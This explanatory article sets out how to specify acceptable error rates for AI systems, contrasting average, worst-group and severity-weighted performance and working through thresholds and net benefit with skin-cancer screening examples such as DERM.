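# Choosing acceptable performance standards for AI systems: average, worst-case and unfamiliar conditions, weighed by the stakes

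## What a performance standard must specify

A performance standard for an AI system is a stated requirement on how often, and in what ways, the system may fail in a given use. Hospitals, regulators and companies set such standards, or should, before they put a system to work, and later use them to decide whether it may stay in service. Aircraft, brakes and reactor controls have had written limits on failure for decades. Such limits are harder to write for machine-learning systems because these systems get their behaviour from examples instead of a programmer's rules, they are routinely wrong some of the time, and nobody can list in advance the inputs on which they will be wrong.

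In an invented example, two systems each handle 10,000 cases a month and get 95% of them right, which leaves 500 mistakes. One recommends films for a streaming service, and the other looks at photographs of skin lesions and decides which ones a dermatologist should see. A bad film recommendation means that someone gives up after ten minutes and picks another film, which is no reason to delay a launch. At the clinic, 200 of the 10,000 lesions are melanomas, a skin cancer that can kill once it spreads. A tool that misses all 200 and raises 300 false alarms is 95% accurate, and so is a tool that finds all 200 and sends 500 healthy people to a dermatologist unnecessarily. The first tool is dangerous, but a clinic might gladly buy the second.

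A few terms help describe what went wrong there. The error rate is the share of cases in which the output is wrong by a stated definition, so 500 wrong calls on 10,000 lesions is an error rate of 5%. Engineers estimate it on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers that they kept out of training, such as 2,000 photographs of lesions whose tissue a laboratory has already examined. Average performance weights cases by how often they occur, so if 95 in 100 of the clinic's patients have light skin, the average mostly reflects performance on light skin. Worst-case performance is performance on the group, the small share of cases or the permitted input where the system does worst, for instance on patients with dark skin if the tool misses most of their melanomas. Unfamiliar conditions are those unlike the system's training data and tests, such as when the clinic starts using a new camera.

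The stakes of an error are how bad it is, which depends on its severity, whether it can be undone and how many people it affects. A missed melanoma is severe and sometimes irreversible, while a dull film recommendation is neither. The same product can make errors with different stakes. Recommending a horror film to a six-year-old is a different mistake from recommending a dull one, and a sensible standard would count it separately.

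### The seven parts

A complete standard states seven things.

1. The unit counted. Errors per image, per patient, per hour and per task are different quantities. If the lesion tool errs on 5% of images, independently each time, then a patient with ten photographed moles has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of at least one wrong call.
2. What counts as a failure. Misses and false alarms need separate counts. Someone also has to decide whether "photograph too blurred to judge" is a failure, a success or neither.
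3. The operating domain, which is the declared range of inputs and settings in which the system may operate. Without one, nobody can tell a broken promise from a misuse.
4. The statistic: an average over all cases, the result for the worst group, or the result for some tail of bad cases.
5. The level required, which is the number people usually quote.
6. The evidence demanded. Zero misses in a test with twelve melanomas proves very little, and a developer's own test on its own patients proves less than an outsider's test on new ones.
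7. What happens on a breach: who must act, how fast, and whether they repair the system, narrow its use or switch it off.

For the two imaginary systems, the parts might look like this (all values invented).

| Part | Lesion tool | Film system |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One patient visit | One evening's row of ten suggestions |
| Failure | A patient with melanoma whom the tool does not refer; needless referrals count separately | The viewer finishes none of the ten films |
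| Operating domain | Adults; photographs from the clinic's own camera | Adult accounts with at least five films in their history |
| Statistic | Miss rate in the skin-tone group where it is highest; needless referrals as an average | Average over all evenings |
| Level | At most 3 misses per 100 patients with melanoma; at most 20 needless referrals per 100 patients without it | At most 5 failures per 100 evenings |
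| Evidence | A test at clinics that supplied no training data, with tissue results as the truth | One month of ordinary viewing logs |
| Breach | The clinic stops the tool the same day and refers everyone | Engineers restore the previous version within a week |

"95% accurate" specifies the level and partly specifies the statistic, since accuracy usually means an average over a test set. It doesn't specify the domain, the evidence, the breach or the unit, and it treats every kind of wrong answer as the same failure. A vendor can then fill these gaps in whichever way flatters the product, without lying. This hardly matters for the film system, because the stakes are low under almost any interpretation, but the clinic has learned almost nothing from the figure.

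### Two engineering cultures

Claims about AI systems often come in this stripped form partly because machine learning and safety engineering grew up separately and measure success differently. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, argues that the two communities must reconcile their different methods, standards and cultures before machine learning can do safety-critical work. George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the committee, and the foundation Open Philanthropy funded the study. The report covers physical systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid as they stood at the end of 2024, and does not focus on chatbots.

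According to the National Academies committee, safety engineers first try to list every harm that a system could cause. They estimate the severity and probability of each harm and combine the two into a risk. They then compare that risk with a tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in the given context, and change the design until the risk falls below it. Often they also divide the tolerable risk among subsystems, so that each has its own target. The same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in military service than in commercial service, and the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than any airline passenger would now. The procedure has a good record in commercial aviation. In 2022, commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day could expect about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

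Machine-learning researchers usually start from a data set. The turning point for modern image recognition came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet sharply improved the accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs with a label for the object in each. A benchmark is a shared test set on which everyone can compare scores, and the score is normally an average. Training works on an average too. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to shrink a loss, a measure of the errors on the training examples, which in its simplest form is

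average loss = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example *n*) / *n*.

If a situation appears once in 10,000 examples, a model that gets it wrong every time loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, even if the situation is a child behind a parked van. The committee was describing this kind of problem when it found that current components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

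*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, which Frueh (2025) wrote for the Academies, describes a webinar at which the committee member Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University distinguished average-case from worst-case accuracy. Machine-learning researchers usually focus on the average case, he said, but the worst case is the concern wherever a machine might hit a pedestrian or a worker. Pappas said that safety engineers restrict the operating domain until they can reach the performance they need, while machine-learning researchers want a model that works everywhere.

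The point about the domain may be the more important one. An ordinary component comes with a written functional specification. The National Academies committee observed that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, which in many projects is data collected for another purpose. So the domain is only implied by whatever the data happened to cover. The committee recounts that drone-racing software that had learned by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed it once the track changed a little. Because nobody had declared a domain, there is no way to say whether the drone had failed or people had raced it outside its domain.

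An average is still the right statistic for the film system, and a shared benchmark lets thousands of researchers compare their work easily. Strict limits on the domain also have a drawback. Engineers want learned components largely because they cope with open worlds, where objects and events appear that no one listed beforehand, and a strict enough limit removes much of the reason to use them. The committee itself warns that setting the tolerable risk too low holds back innovation. Yet it asks for components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating domain, which makes sense only once someone has written that domain down.

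The complaint is no longer limited to physical machines. In a policy paper on machine learning, the New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, cites the committee and says that large language models' benchmark scores keep rising without matching gains in real-world reliability. That may well be right for many uses, but to check it for any one use, someone would first have to define a failure and choose the unit for counting failures. A benchmark score alone does not settle these choices.

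### Checking 97.0% against one in a billion

The committee illustrated the difference between the cultures with two numbers. It wrote that the best computer-vision algorithm classifies 97.0% of ImageNet images correctly, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system with an algorithmic component is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. It concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. That conclusion is sound for a component in which any mistake could kill someone, but the comparison between the two numbers is weaker.

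The committee's footnote for the 97.0% figure cites *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), a paper on how to enlarge image-recognition networks efficiently. Its largest model scored 84.3% by "top-1" accuracy and 97.0% by "top-5". Top-1 accuracy counts an image as correct if the model's best guess is right, while top-5 accuracy counts it as correct if the right label is among the five best guesses. By the top-5 rule, the lesion tool would be correct on a melanoma if "melanoma" appeared anywhere in its list of five diagnoses. The abstract of *EfficientNet* on Google's research site confirms that the committee's figure is top-5 accuracy, because it gives nearly the same figure, 97.1%, with that label. With one guess per image, the error rate is 15.7%, more than five times the 3.0% that the committee's sentence implies.

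The measurement is reliable. When Tan and Le submitted predictions for 100,000 separate test images, the top-5 score was 96.94%, against 96.97% on the validation images that researchers usually report. But "correct classifications" suggests a different measurement, and a 2019 paper is weak support for a claim about the best algorithm at the end of 2024. In the first chapter, the National Academies committee makes a second version of the contrast, comparing 95% with the target in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. It printed that target with one nine too many, and its footnote cites the AlexNet paper, which is about image recognition.

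A bigger problem with the one-in-a-billion figure is that the summary gives it no unit. In aviation, where the number is most familiar, the unit is the flight hour. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator on the safety of aircraft systems, defines the rate as the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur over the operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total hours. The limit of 10⁻⁹ applies to catastrophic conditions, meaning those that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The word "error" also has a different meaning in the FAA guidance, where it refers to a mistake by the crew, a maintenance worker or a developer. A network that labels a school bus an ostrich may be working as designed, with no error in that sense. Road-vehicle engineers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for the risk that a system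 works as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities.

To get from errors per image to catastrophes per hour takes three more quantities:

catastrophes per hour = images per hour × error rate × share of errors that are dangerous × chance that a dangerous error gets past the rest of the system.

Suppose a car's camera delivers ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour (an invented figure). An error rate of 3% then means 1,080 errors an hour, and to stay within 10⁻⁹ the product of the last two factors must be no more than about one in a trillion. If the system uses the same network only once an hour, that product can be as high as about one in 30 million. The network's accuracy is 97.0% in both cases. Its mistakes may also be mostly harmless, such as confusing two breeds of dog, or they may cluster on the one kind of pedestrian that the training data lacked. The benchmark score can be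 the same either way, so the gap between 97.0% and 99.9999999% does not measure how far short a component falls.

The aviation rate is itself an average, taken over every hour that a fleet flies. Aviation safety addresses the worst case mostly through other requirements. Engineers must take bad weather and the phase of flight into account when they judge a failure condition. They must also assume that any single element will fail, however unlikely that is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. The FAA calls the numerical values guidelines, and a design that meets them has some evidence in its favour but not necessarily enough. Engineers predict the aviation rate by analysing the design, whereas Tan and Le measured theirs by counting right answers.

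The committee wanted engineers to build systems that stay safe when a machine-learning component errs, for example by using radar to back up a camera. It did not ask the component to reach nine nines unaided, and in such a system the component's own target can be far looser. An error rate that suits a whole aircraft, measured per hour, can be absurd for a component, measured per image. For the imaginary lesion tool, at 10,000 lesions a month, a limit of one error in a billion lesions would allow one wrong call in about 8,300 years, and no dermatologist comes anywhere near that accuracy.

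## What an average score hides

An accuracy figure combines mistakes that differ in kind, affect different people and have very different consequences. Reporting each type of error separately takes only one or two more numbers and is enough to expose many misleading claims.

### By type of error

In a hypothetical screening programme, 10,000 people send in a photograph of a mole, and 100 of them have melanoma. Software that always answers "no melanoma" is 99% accurate because it is right about the other 9,900 people, but it misses all 100 cases. The cause is what machine-learning researchers call class imbalance, where one answer is so much more common than the other that it largely determines the score. Fraud detection has the same problem because most people do not commit fraud.

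Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool finds, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. Accuracy is a weighted average of the two:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity,

where prevalence is the share of people who have the disease. At a prevalence of 1%, specificity counts 99 times as much as sensitivity, simply because melanoma is rare.

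Suppose the programme can buy either tool A, with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, or tool B, with 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| | Always "no" | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas missed, of 100 | 100 | 5 | 30 |
| False alarms, of 9,900 healthy people | 0 | 1,485 | 198 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 85.1% | 97.7% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 0% | 95% | 70% |
| Precision | undefined | 6.0% | 26.1% |
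| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 90% | 84% |
| F1 score | 0 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Negative predictive value | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Tool B is more accurate than tool A but misses six times as many melanomas. Ranking all three by accuracy puts the program that does nothing first and tool A last, the reverse of their order by melanomas found. Whether tool A is the better purchase depends on how many false alarms the clinic considers as bad as one miss, because it finds 25 more melanomas than tool B but raises 1,287 more false alarms. A buyer who chooses by accuracy is treating one false alarm as equally bad as one miss, and may not notice.

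Regulators accept tools like A. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised DermaSensor, a device that helps doctors who are not dermatologists to judge suspicious lesions. *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* reports that in its main trial the device had a sensitivity of 95.5%, against 83% for primary care physicians, but a specificity of only 20.7%.

### What the other measures leave out

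The table supports the argument in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) that choosing a measure is partly a value judgement, because each measure treats some errors as more important than others.

Recall, another name for sensitivity, accounts for misses but not false alarms, so a tool that refers everybody to a dermatologist has a recall of 100%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Tool A's precision of 6.0% means dermatologists would see about 17 people for each melanoma they found. Precision doesn't account for misses, so a tool that flagged only one obvious melanoma and missed the other 99 would have a precision of 100%. Precision also depends on prevalence, so the same tool would have a higher precision in a clinic where more patients have melanoma.

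Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A program that always answers "no" scores only 50%, the same as a coin toss. But in this programme, one more missed melanoma lowers balanced accuracy by exactly as much as 99 more false alarms. Nobody chose that weighting, which comes from the ratio of healthy people to sick ones, though it might be reasonable for melanoma.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low if either of them is low, so a tool cannot score well by neglecting one. But a reader who sees 0.38 cannot tell whether the problem is misses or false alarms, and the score leaves out the healthy people whom the tool correctly cleared. A more general F-score has a parameter, β, which sets how much recall counts relative to precision. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, the effect of β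 is not linear, so it is hard to translate a preference into a value. For example, tool A scores higher than tool B only when β exceeds 5.8, a threshold few people could have guessed beforehand.

Most classifiers give each case a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless mole, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, it measures how well the model separates the two classes overall but not how the tool performs at the threshold the clinic uses. Tools A and B could be the same model with different thresholds, and their AUROC would then be identical. When the disease is rare, a model with a high AUROC can also have a precision like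 tool A's.

### The app with 99.8%

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues open their paper with an app that claims to detect melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". They correctly point out that a program that always answered "no" could score about as well in the general population, but the 99.8% is almost certainly not an accuracy. Their source is a 2025 Associated Press news item, *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate*, about DERM, a tool from the British company Skin Analytics. The full headline ends with "in ruling out cancer". Philpott (2024), in *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics’ DERM AI melanoma tool*, had already given 99.8% as DERM's negative predictive value, which is the share of cleared lesions that really are free of cancer. The figure for dermatologists who saw patients face to face was 98.9%.

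DERM's overall accuracy is far lower. NICE, which assesses health technology for England's National Health Service, reports in its *Committee discussion* that 6% of urgent skin-cancer referrals turn out to be cancer. In company data, DERM had a sensitivity of 97%, and its specificity ranged from 45% to 73% across studies. The formula above then gives an accuracy of roughly 48% to 74%, though this combines figures from different studies. A program that cleared everyone would score 94%, but it would find no cancers. DERM finds nearly all of them, so it may still be well worth having.

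Negative predictive value can also make a tool look better than it is. Tool B misses 30 of every 100 melanomas, yet 99.7% of the people it clears are healthy. When a disease is rare, nearly everyone cleared by any tool is healthy.

The number also changes with the patients. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital department in the north-west of England. It found a sensitivity of 95.3%, a specificity of 21% and a negative predictive value of 85%. The negative predictive value was below the earlier 99.8% because the study calculated these rates on 353 lesions that doctors had found suspicious enough to biopsy, and about four in ten of those were cancer. The harmless lesions among them were presumably the ones that most resembled cancer, which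 would explain the low specificity. A study of a related device, DERM+, also used biopsied lesions and found a specificity of 24.4%, as HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reported.

Skin Analytics (2026) announced in October 2026 that DERM would go live across 18 more hospital trusts, and wrote that DERM "correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". The company presumably means that 99.5% of the lesions DERM clears are harmless. A patient could easily take it to mean that DERM clears 99.5% of healthy people. That figure would be a specificity, and no study that NICE considered found one above 74%.

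### By group

Suppose a tool gets 98% of cases right in a group that makes up nine-tenths of its patients, and 70% right in the rest. Its average is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%. The error rate in the small group is 30%, fifteen times the rate in the large group, so a tenth of the patients experience more than 60% of the errors. The average would rise by the same 0.9 points whether an engineer improved accuracy in the small group from 70% to 79% or in the large group from 98% to 99%.

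The average also doesn't show how far accuracy falls in the worst group. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, trained ordinary models on two sets of hospital data. On a registry of heart patients, average accuracy was 95.1%, and the worst group had 93.3% when patients were grouped by age and gender. On intensive-care records, the average was 80.0%, and the worst group had 72.1% when patients were grouped by race and gender.

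In practice the small group can be far smaller than a tenth. Stakeholders told NICE that people from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5% of skin-cancer diagnoses in the UK. If a tool missed every one of those cancers and found 97% of everyone else's, its overall sensitivity would still be above 96.5%. There is no evidence that DERM does this. The company's data showed no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but the committee thought there were too few data to rely on. NICE advised, in guidance last reviewed in March 2026, that a health professional should check the tool's decisions for these patients. In Earnshaw and colleagues' study, four of the 1,230 lesions came from patients the hospital had recorded as African.

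Which group a model serves worst can depend on which error is counted. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. It was 87% accurate for White patients and 83% accurate for Black patients, so judged by accuracy alone, it seemed to serve Black patients worse. But it found 60% of the enlarged hearts in Black patients and only 43% in White patients. The lower accuracy for Black patients came from extra false alarms and a different mix of sick and healthy people. Anyone setting a limit for the worst-served group therefore has to specify the error as well as the group.

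### Groups that nobody recorded

Hospitals record age and sex, so an auditor can split a model's results by them, but many differences between cases that affect the model's performance are not recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets of cases within one label. A model can fail on one of these subsets while its overall score stays high.

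Their best-known example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of an existing model built on a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether it had a drain, and 80% did. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for the cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It had apparently learned, in part, to recognise the treatment. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the model was weakest on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

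In the same paper, a hip-fracture model found 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the 90.0% depends on about four misses. A doctor could have listed "subtle" as a category in advance, but few people would have thought to list "drain", and someone had to find it by looking at the errors.

Reviewing errors by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search. Bissoto and colleagues did this with the heart model, holding out 22,281 X-rays from a data set of 223,228 for the test. The model was 87% accurate overall, but its sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts it found, was only 47%. Based on the published rates, a program that never reported an enlarged heart would have been roughly 85% accurate. When the team split the test images by recorded attributes such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray, accuracy ranged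 from 80% to 94% and sensitivity from 39% to 60%. They then used an algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups, based on the model's predictions and on visual features from a second, general-purpose image model. Across these groups, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% and sensitivity from 10% to 98%.

The wider range is partly a product of the method. The algorithm used the model's predictions to form groups, so it was able to put the images that the model had called positive into one group. That group had the 98% sensitivity and the 61% accuracy, with a specificity of 2%. Almost any classifier would produce such a group. Prevalence also varied from 8% to 61%, which changes accuracy by itself. Other groups are more worrying. One consisted largely of men with a high body-mass index, and the model found about 10% of the enlarged hearts in it, though with a wide margin of error. Two groups with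 similar recorded attributes, both with many tubes and other support devices, had sensitivities of 39% and 15%, and nothing in the records explained the difference. Sensitivity still differed significantly in 7 of the 15 groups after a correction for the number of comparisons, which is needed because some groups will look bad by chance when there are enough of them.

Automatic grouping can also miss some causes of failure. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that engineers train deep networks to disregard irrelevant variation in an image. If a subtle difference in how a scanner took the picture causes failures, the network's features may contain little trace of it, and an algorithm that sorts images by those features can miss it.

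Some training methods minimise the error in the worst-performing group on a list. Gourabathina and colleagues showed that these methods give no direct control over the error in a group missing from the list, and may leave that group worse off than ordinary training would. The algorithmic search is therefore worth running, but a doctor needs to follow up any groups it finds, and finding none is weak evidence that none exist.

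### By severity

A miss rate counts every missed cancer equally, but two errors of the same type, in the same group, can differ greatly in harm. Earnshaw and colleagues found seven cancers that DERM had labelled as something else. It had labelled three basal cell carcinomas and one squamous cell carcinoma as benign, and two basal cell carcinomas and an invasive melanoma as actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch of skin. Dermatologists caught all seven, either by reviewing the photographs or in the clinic. Basal cell carcinoma usually grows slowly and rarely spreads, so a few months' delay often does limited harm, but the same delay with an invasive melanoma can be fatal.

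Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that this pattern can be expected in medicine because serious disease is generally less common than mild disease, so the most dangerous cases tend to have the least weight in an average. A model for spotting abnormal bone X-rays had an AUROC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 on degenerative joint disease. They judged, however, that this gap would rarely matter, because the condition is seldom urgent or unexpected.

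The remedy is to count errors separately by severity, such as missed melanomas, missed slow-growing cancers and needless referrals, before combining them into one number. Combining them requires giving each class a weight, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that some ethicists reject weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service at all.

### When an average is the right statistic

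An average works well for the imaginary film system. Suppose it fails on 5 evenings in 100 and a viewer uses it on 300 evenings a year. If failures are independent and equally likely for everyone, viewers will have 15 bad evenings a year on average, and about 95% of them will have between 8 and 22, so the average describes almost everyone's year fairly well. Each failure is also minor and easy to undo, and the person who sits through a bad suggestion also gets the good ones.

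The same 5% could also mean that the system works perfectly for 19 viewers in 20 and fails the twentieth every night, perhaps because she only watches films in a language it barely covers. The failures are then no longer independent, and no viewer experiences a 5% failure rate. So even a film company should check how failures are spread across its customers before it relies on the average.

An average also misleads when the benefits and the errors go to different people. *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, uses the example of software that filters job applications. If the software lets an unqualified candidate through, the employer and the candidate waste some time on an interview. If it rejects a qualified candidate, she loses a chance at the job and gains nothing from the hours the employer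 saves. Similarly, when an AI tool misses a patient's melanoma, its thousands of correct answers about other people don't help that patient.

The clinic's false alarms are more like the film system case. A needless referral usually means some worry and a wasted afternoon, and everyone who is screened accepts that risk for the chance of an early diagnosis. It would still be unfair if most of the false alarms fell on one group. But a manager booking dermatologists needs the average. Tool A's 15% false-alarm rate among 9,900 healthy people leads to 1,485 unnecessary appointments, regardless of who those people are.

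## Turning the stakes of a task into tolerable error rates

In the hypothetical screening programme, tool A finds 95 of the 100 melanomas and sends 1,485 healthy people to a dermatologist, while tool B finds 70 and sends 198. To choose between them, the programme has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Even the better tool could be too harmful to use, so the programme also has to decide how much total harm it will accept.

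### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Let R be the cost ratio, the number of false alarms that the programme considers as bad as one miss. If a false alarm is one unit of harm, a miss is R units. Suppose the software gives a mole a probability *p* of being melanoma. If the programme refers the patient, the referral is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected harm is 1 − *p*. If it clears the patient, it misses a melanoma with probability *p*, so the expected harm is *p* × R. Referring is better when

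1 − *p* < *p* × R, or equivalently *p* > 1 / (1 + R).

For example, *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* takes a missed cancer to be 4 times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, which gives a threshold of 1/5, or 20%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. A threshold of 50%, the default in much classification software, is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

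Doctors have reasoned this way for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Above the lower one, a test is worth its risks, and above the higher one, a doctor should treat without testing further. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) stated the general rule for machine learning, which is to assign a loss to each possible answer for each possible truth and give the answer with the lowest expected loss.

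The list can have more than two kinds of case, so it can account for severity. Suppose a missed melanoma is as bad as 99 false alarms and a missed slow-growing cancer is as bad as 5. A lesion has a 0.5% chance of being melanoma and a 10% chance of being a slow-growing cancer. Clearing it has an expected harm of 0.005 × 99 + 0.10 × 5 = 0.995. Referring it has an expected harm of 0.895, which is the chance that it is neither cancer and the referral is a false alarm. The programme should refer the patient, although the chance of melanoma is only half the 1% threshold.

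The same arithmetic can be used to compare whole tools. Tool A's total harm is 5R + 1,485 and tool B's is 30R + 198. A is therefore better when 25R exceeds 1,287, or when a miss is worse than about 51 false alarms. The programme could also refer everyone, with 9,900 false alarms and no misses, or refer nobody and miss all 100 melanomas. Each of these four policies is best for some range of R.

| Cost ratio R | Policy with the least total harm |
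|---|---|
| Below about 2.8 | Refer nobody |
| About 2.8 to 51 | Tool B |
| About 51 to 1,683 | Tool A |
| Above 1,683 | Refer everyone |

Here, people only need to agree that a missed melanoma is as bad as somewhere between 51 and 1,683 false alarms. They don't have to decide whether the number is 90 or 110, which few people could do.

One way to find R is to ask a doctor how many needless procedures she would accept to find one cancer. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a urologist who would do at most 10 prostate biopsies to find one aggressive cancer. Her threshold is a 10% risk of aggressive cancer, so she considers a miss 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy (R = 9). They doubt that a threshold below 2% or 3% would be reasonable for prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but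 think it might be plausible for skin biopsy. Thresholds of 3% and 2% correspond to R of about 32 and 49, so a dermatologist who chose either would narrowly prefer tool B. But a false alarm in the screening programme leads to an appointment, and only some appointments lead to a biopsy, which is a reason to set R higher.

Evidence about treatment can also help set the threshold. In another of their examples, a drug reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only when a patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If the drug reduced the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%, because missing a case is worse when the treatment works better.

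The threshold rule works only if the software's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 1 in 100 of the moles it rates at 1% are melanomas. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by ten would not change the ranking of patients, so the AUROC would stay the same. But a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy. A developer can correct the probabilities or look for the threshold that leads to the least total harm from errors on test cases.

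### Net benefit

Net benefit combines the two kinds of error into one number, using the chosen R. It is the main measure in decision curve analysis, which Vickers and a colleague introduced in 2006. The formula is

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) / R.

The first term is the share of all patients who have the disease and get a referral. The second is the share who get a referral but don't have the disease, divided by R to express it in the same unit as the first. Vickers and colleagues compare this to the currency conversion a wine importer needs to calculate her profit when she buys in euros and sells in dollars.

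At R = 99 and a prevalence of 1%, the results are:

- Tool A: 0.95 × 0.01 − 0.15 × 0.99 / 99 = 0.0095 − 0.0015 = 0.0080
- Tool B: 0.70 × 0.01 − 0.02 × 0.99 / 99 = 0.0070 − 0.0002 = 0.0068
- Refer everyone: 0.01 − 0.99 / 99 = 0

Tool A is therefore worth as much as an imaginary tool that found 80 melanomas per 10,000 people with no false alarms, and tool B as much as one that found 68. Referring nobody always scores 0. Referring everyone also scores 0 here, because R = 99 gives a threshold of 1%, which is exactly the average person's risk. At R = 40 the order of the tools reverses, and A scores 0.0058 while B scores 0.0065.

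If the programme currently refers everyone, the result may be easier to understand as the number of needless referrals avoided. Tool A avoids 8,415, but its five misses are as bad as 495 false alarms. Subtracting those leaves a net 7,920 needless referrals avoided, or about 79 per 100 people screened.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calculates net benefit for ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The test data covered 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer. At a threshold of 10%, which means R = 9, the model correctly classed 414 women as high risk, missed 20 and raised 164 false alarms. Its net benefit was 0.44, and the same formula gives 0.43 for advanced surgery on everyone. This small difference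 is equivalent to avoiding about 13 unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women, after subtracting 9 for each missed cancer.

ADNEX was also poorly calibrated on these patients, who had 23% more cancers than it predicted. Van Calster and colleagues found that the threshold with the lowest total loss at R = 9 was 6% instead of 10%.

Net benefit is awkward to compare across clinics because its maximum is the prevalence. A perfect tool would score 0.01 in the screening programme and 0.49 among the ADNEX patients. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls this unintuitive. Dividing by the prevalence gives tool A 80% of the maximum and tool B 68%, but Van Calster and colleagues report that decision scientists object to the division because it hides how much more good a tool can do where the disease is common.

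Uncertainty about R is easier to deal with, because a decision curve plots net benefit for every threshold in a plausible range. If one tool is best throughout that range, it is the right choice whatever the exact R. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares these plots with cost curves, which show the expected loss as the relative cost of the two errors varies. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses a decision curve for a model that classifies cell samples, and interprets it between thresholds of 5% and 30% (R from 19 down to about 2.3), which shows how far the result depends on R, as a single threshold would not.

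This is still unusual in machine learning. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from three major conferences and found that most used either one fixed threshold or a measure based only on the highest-scoring cases. They propose a version of the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome) that covers only the thresholds someone might reasonably use.

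### Setting the level

A tool can have the highest net benefit and still harm more people than a clinic is willing to accept. To set a limit, start from the harm and work back to an error rate:

tolerable error rate = tolerated serious harms / (cases at risk × chance that an error ends in serious harm).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the programme screens 10,000 people a year, 100 of whom have melanoma, and that one missed melanoma in five leads to a death or another serious harm that a prompt referral would have prevented. If the programme accepts one such harm a year, the tolerable miss rate is 1 / (100 × 0.2) = 5%, so the tool needs a sensitivity of at least 95%. Tool A just meets this requirement. Tool B's 30 misses would lead to six serious harms a year.

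False alarms need their own calculation. If one needless referral in 10,000 caused a serious harm, such as a bad infection after a biopsy, the formula would give 1 / (9,900 × 0.0001), or about 101%, so the tool could refer every healthy person and stay within the limit. The number of appointments that dermatologists can offer is the tighter restriction on false alarms.

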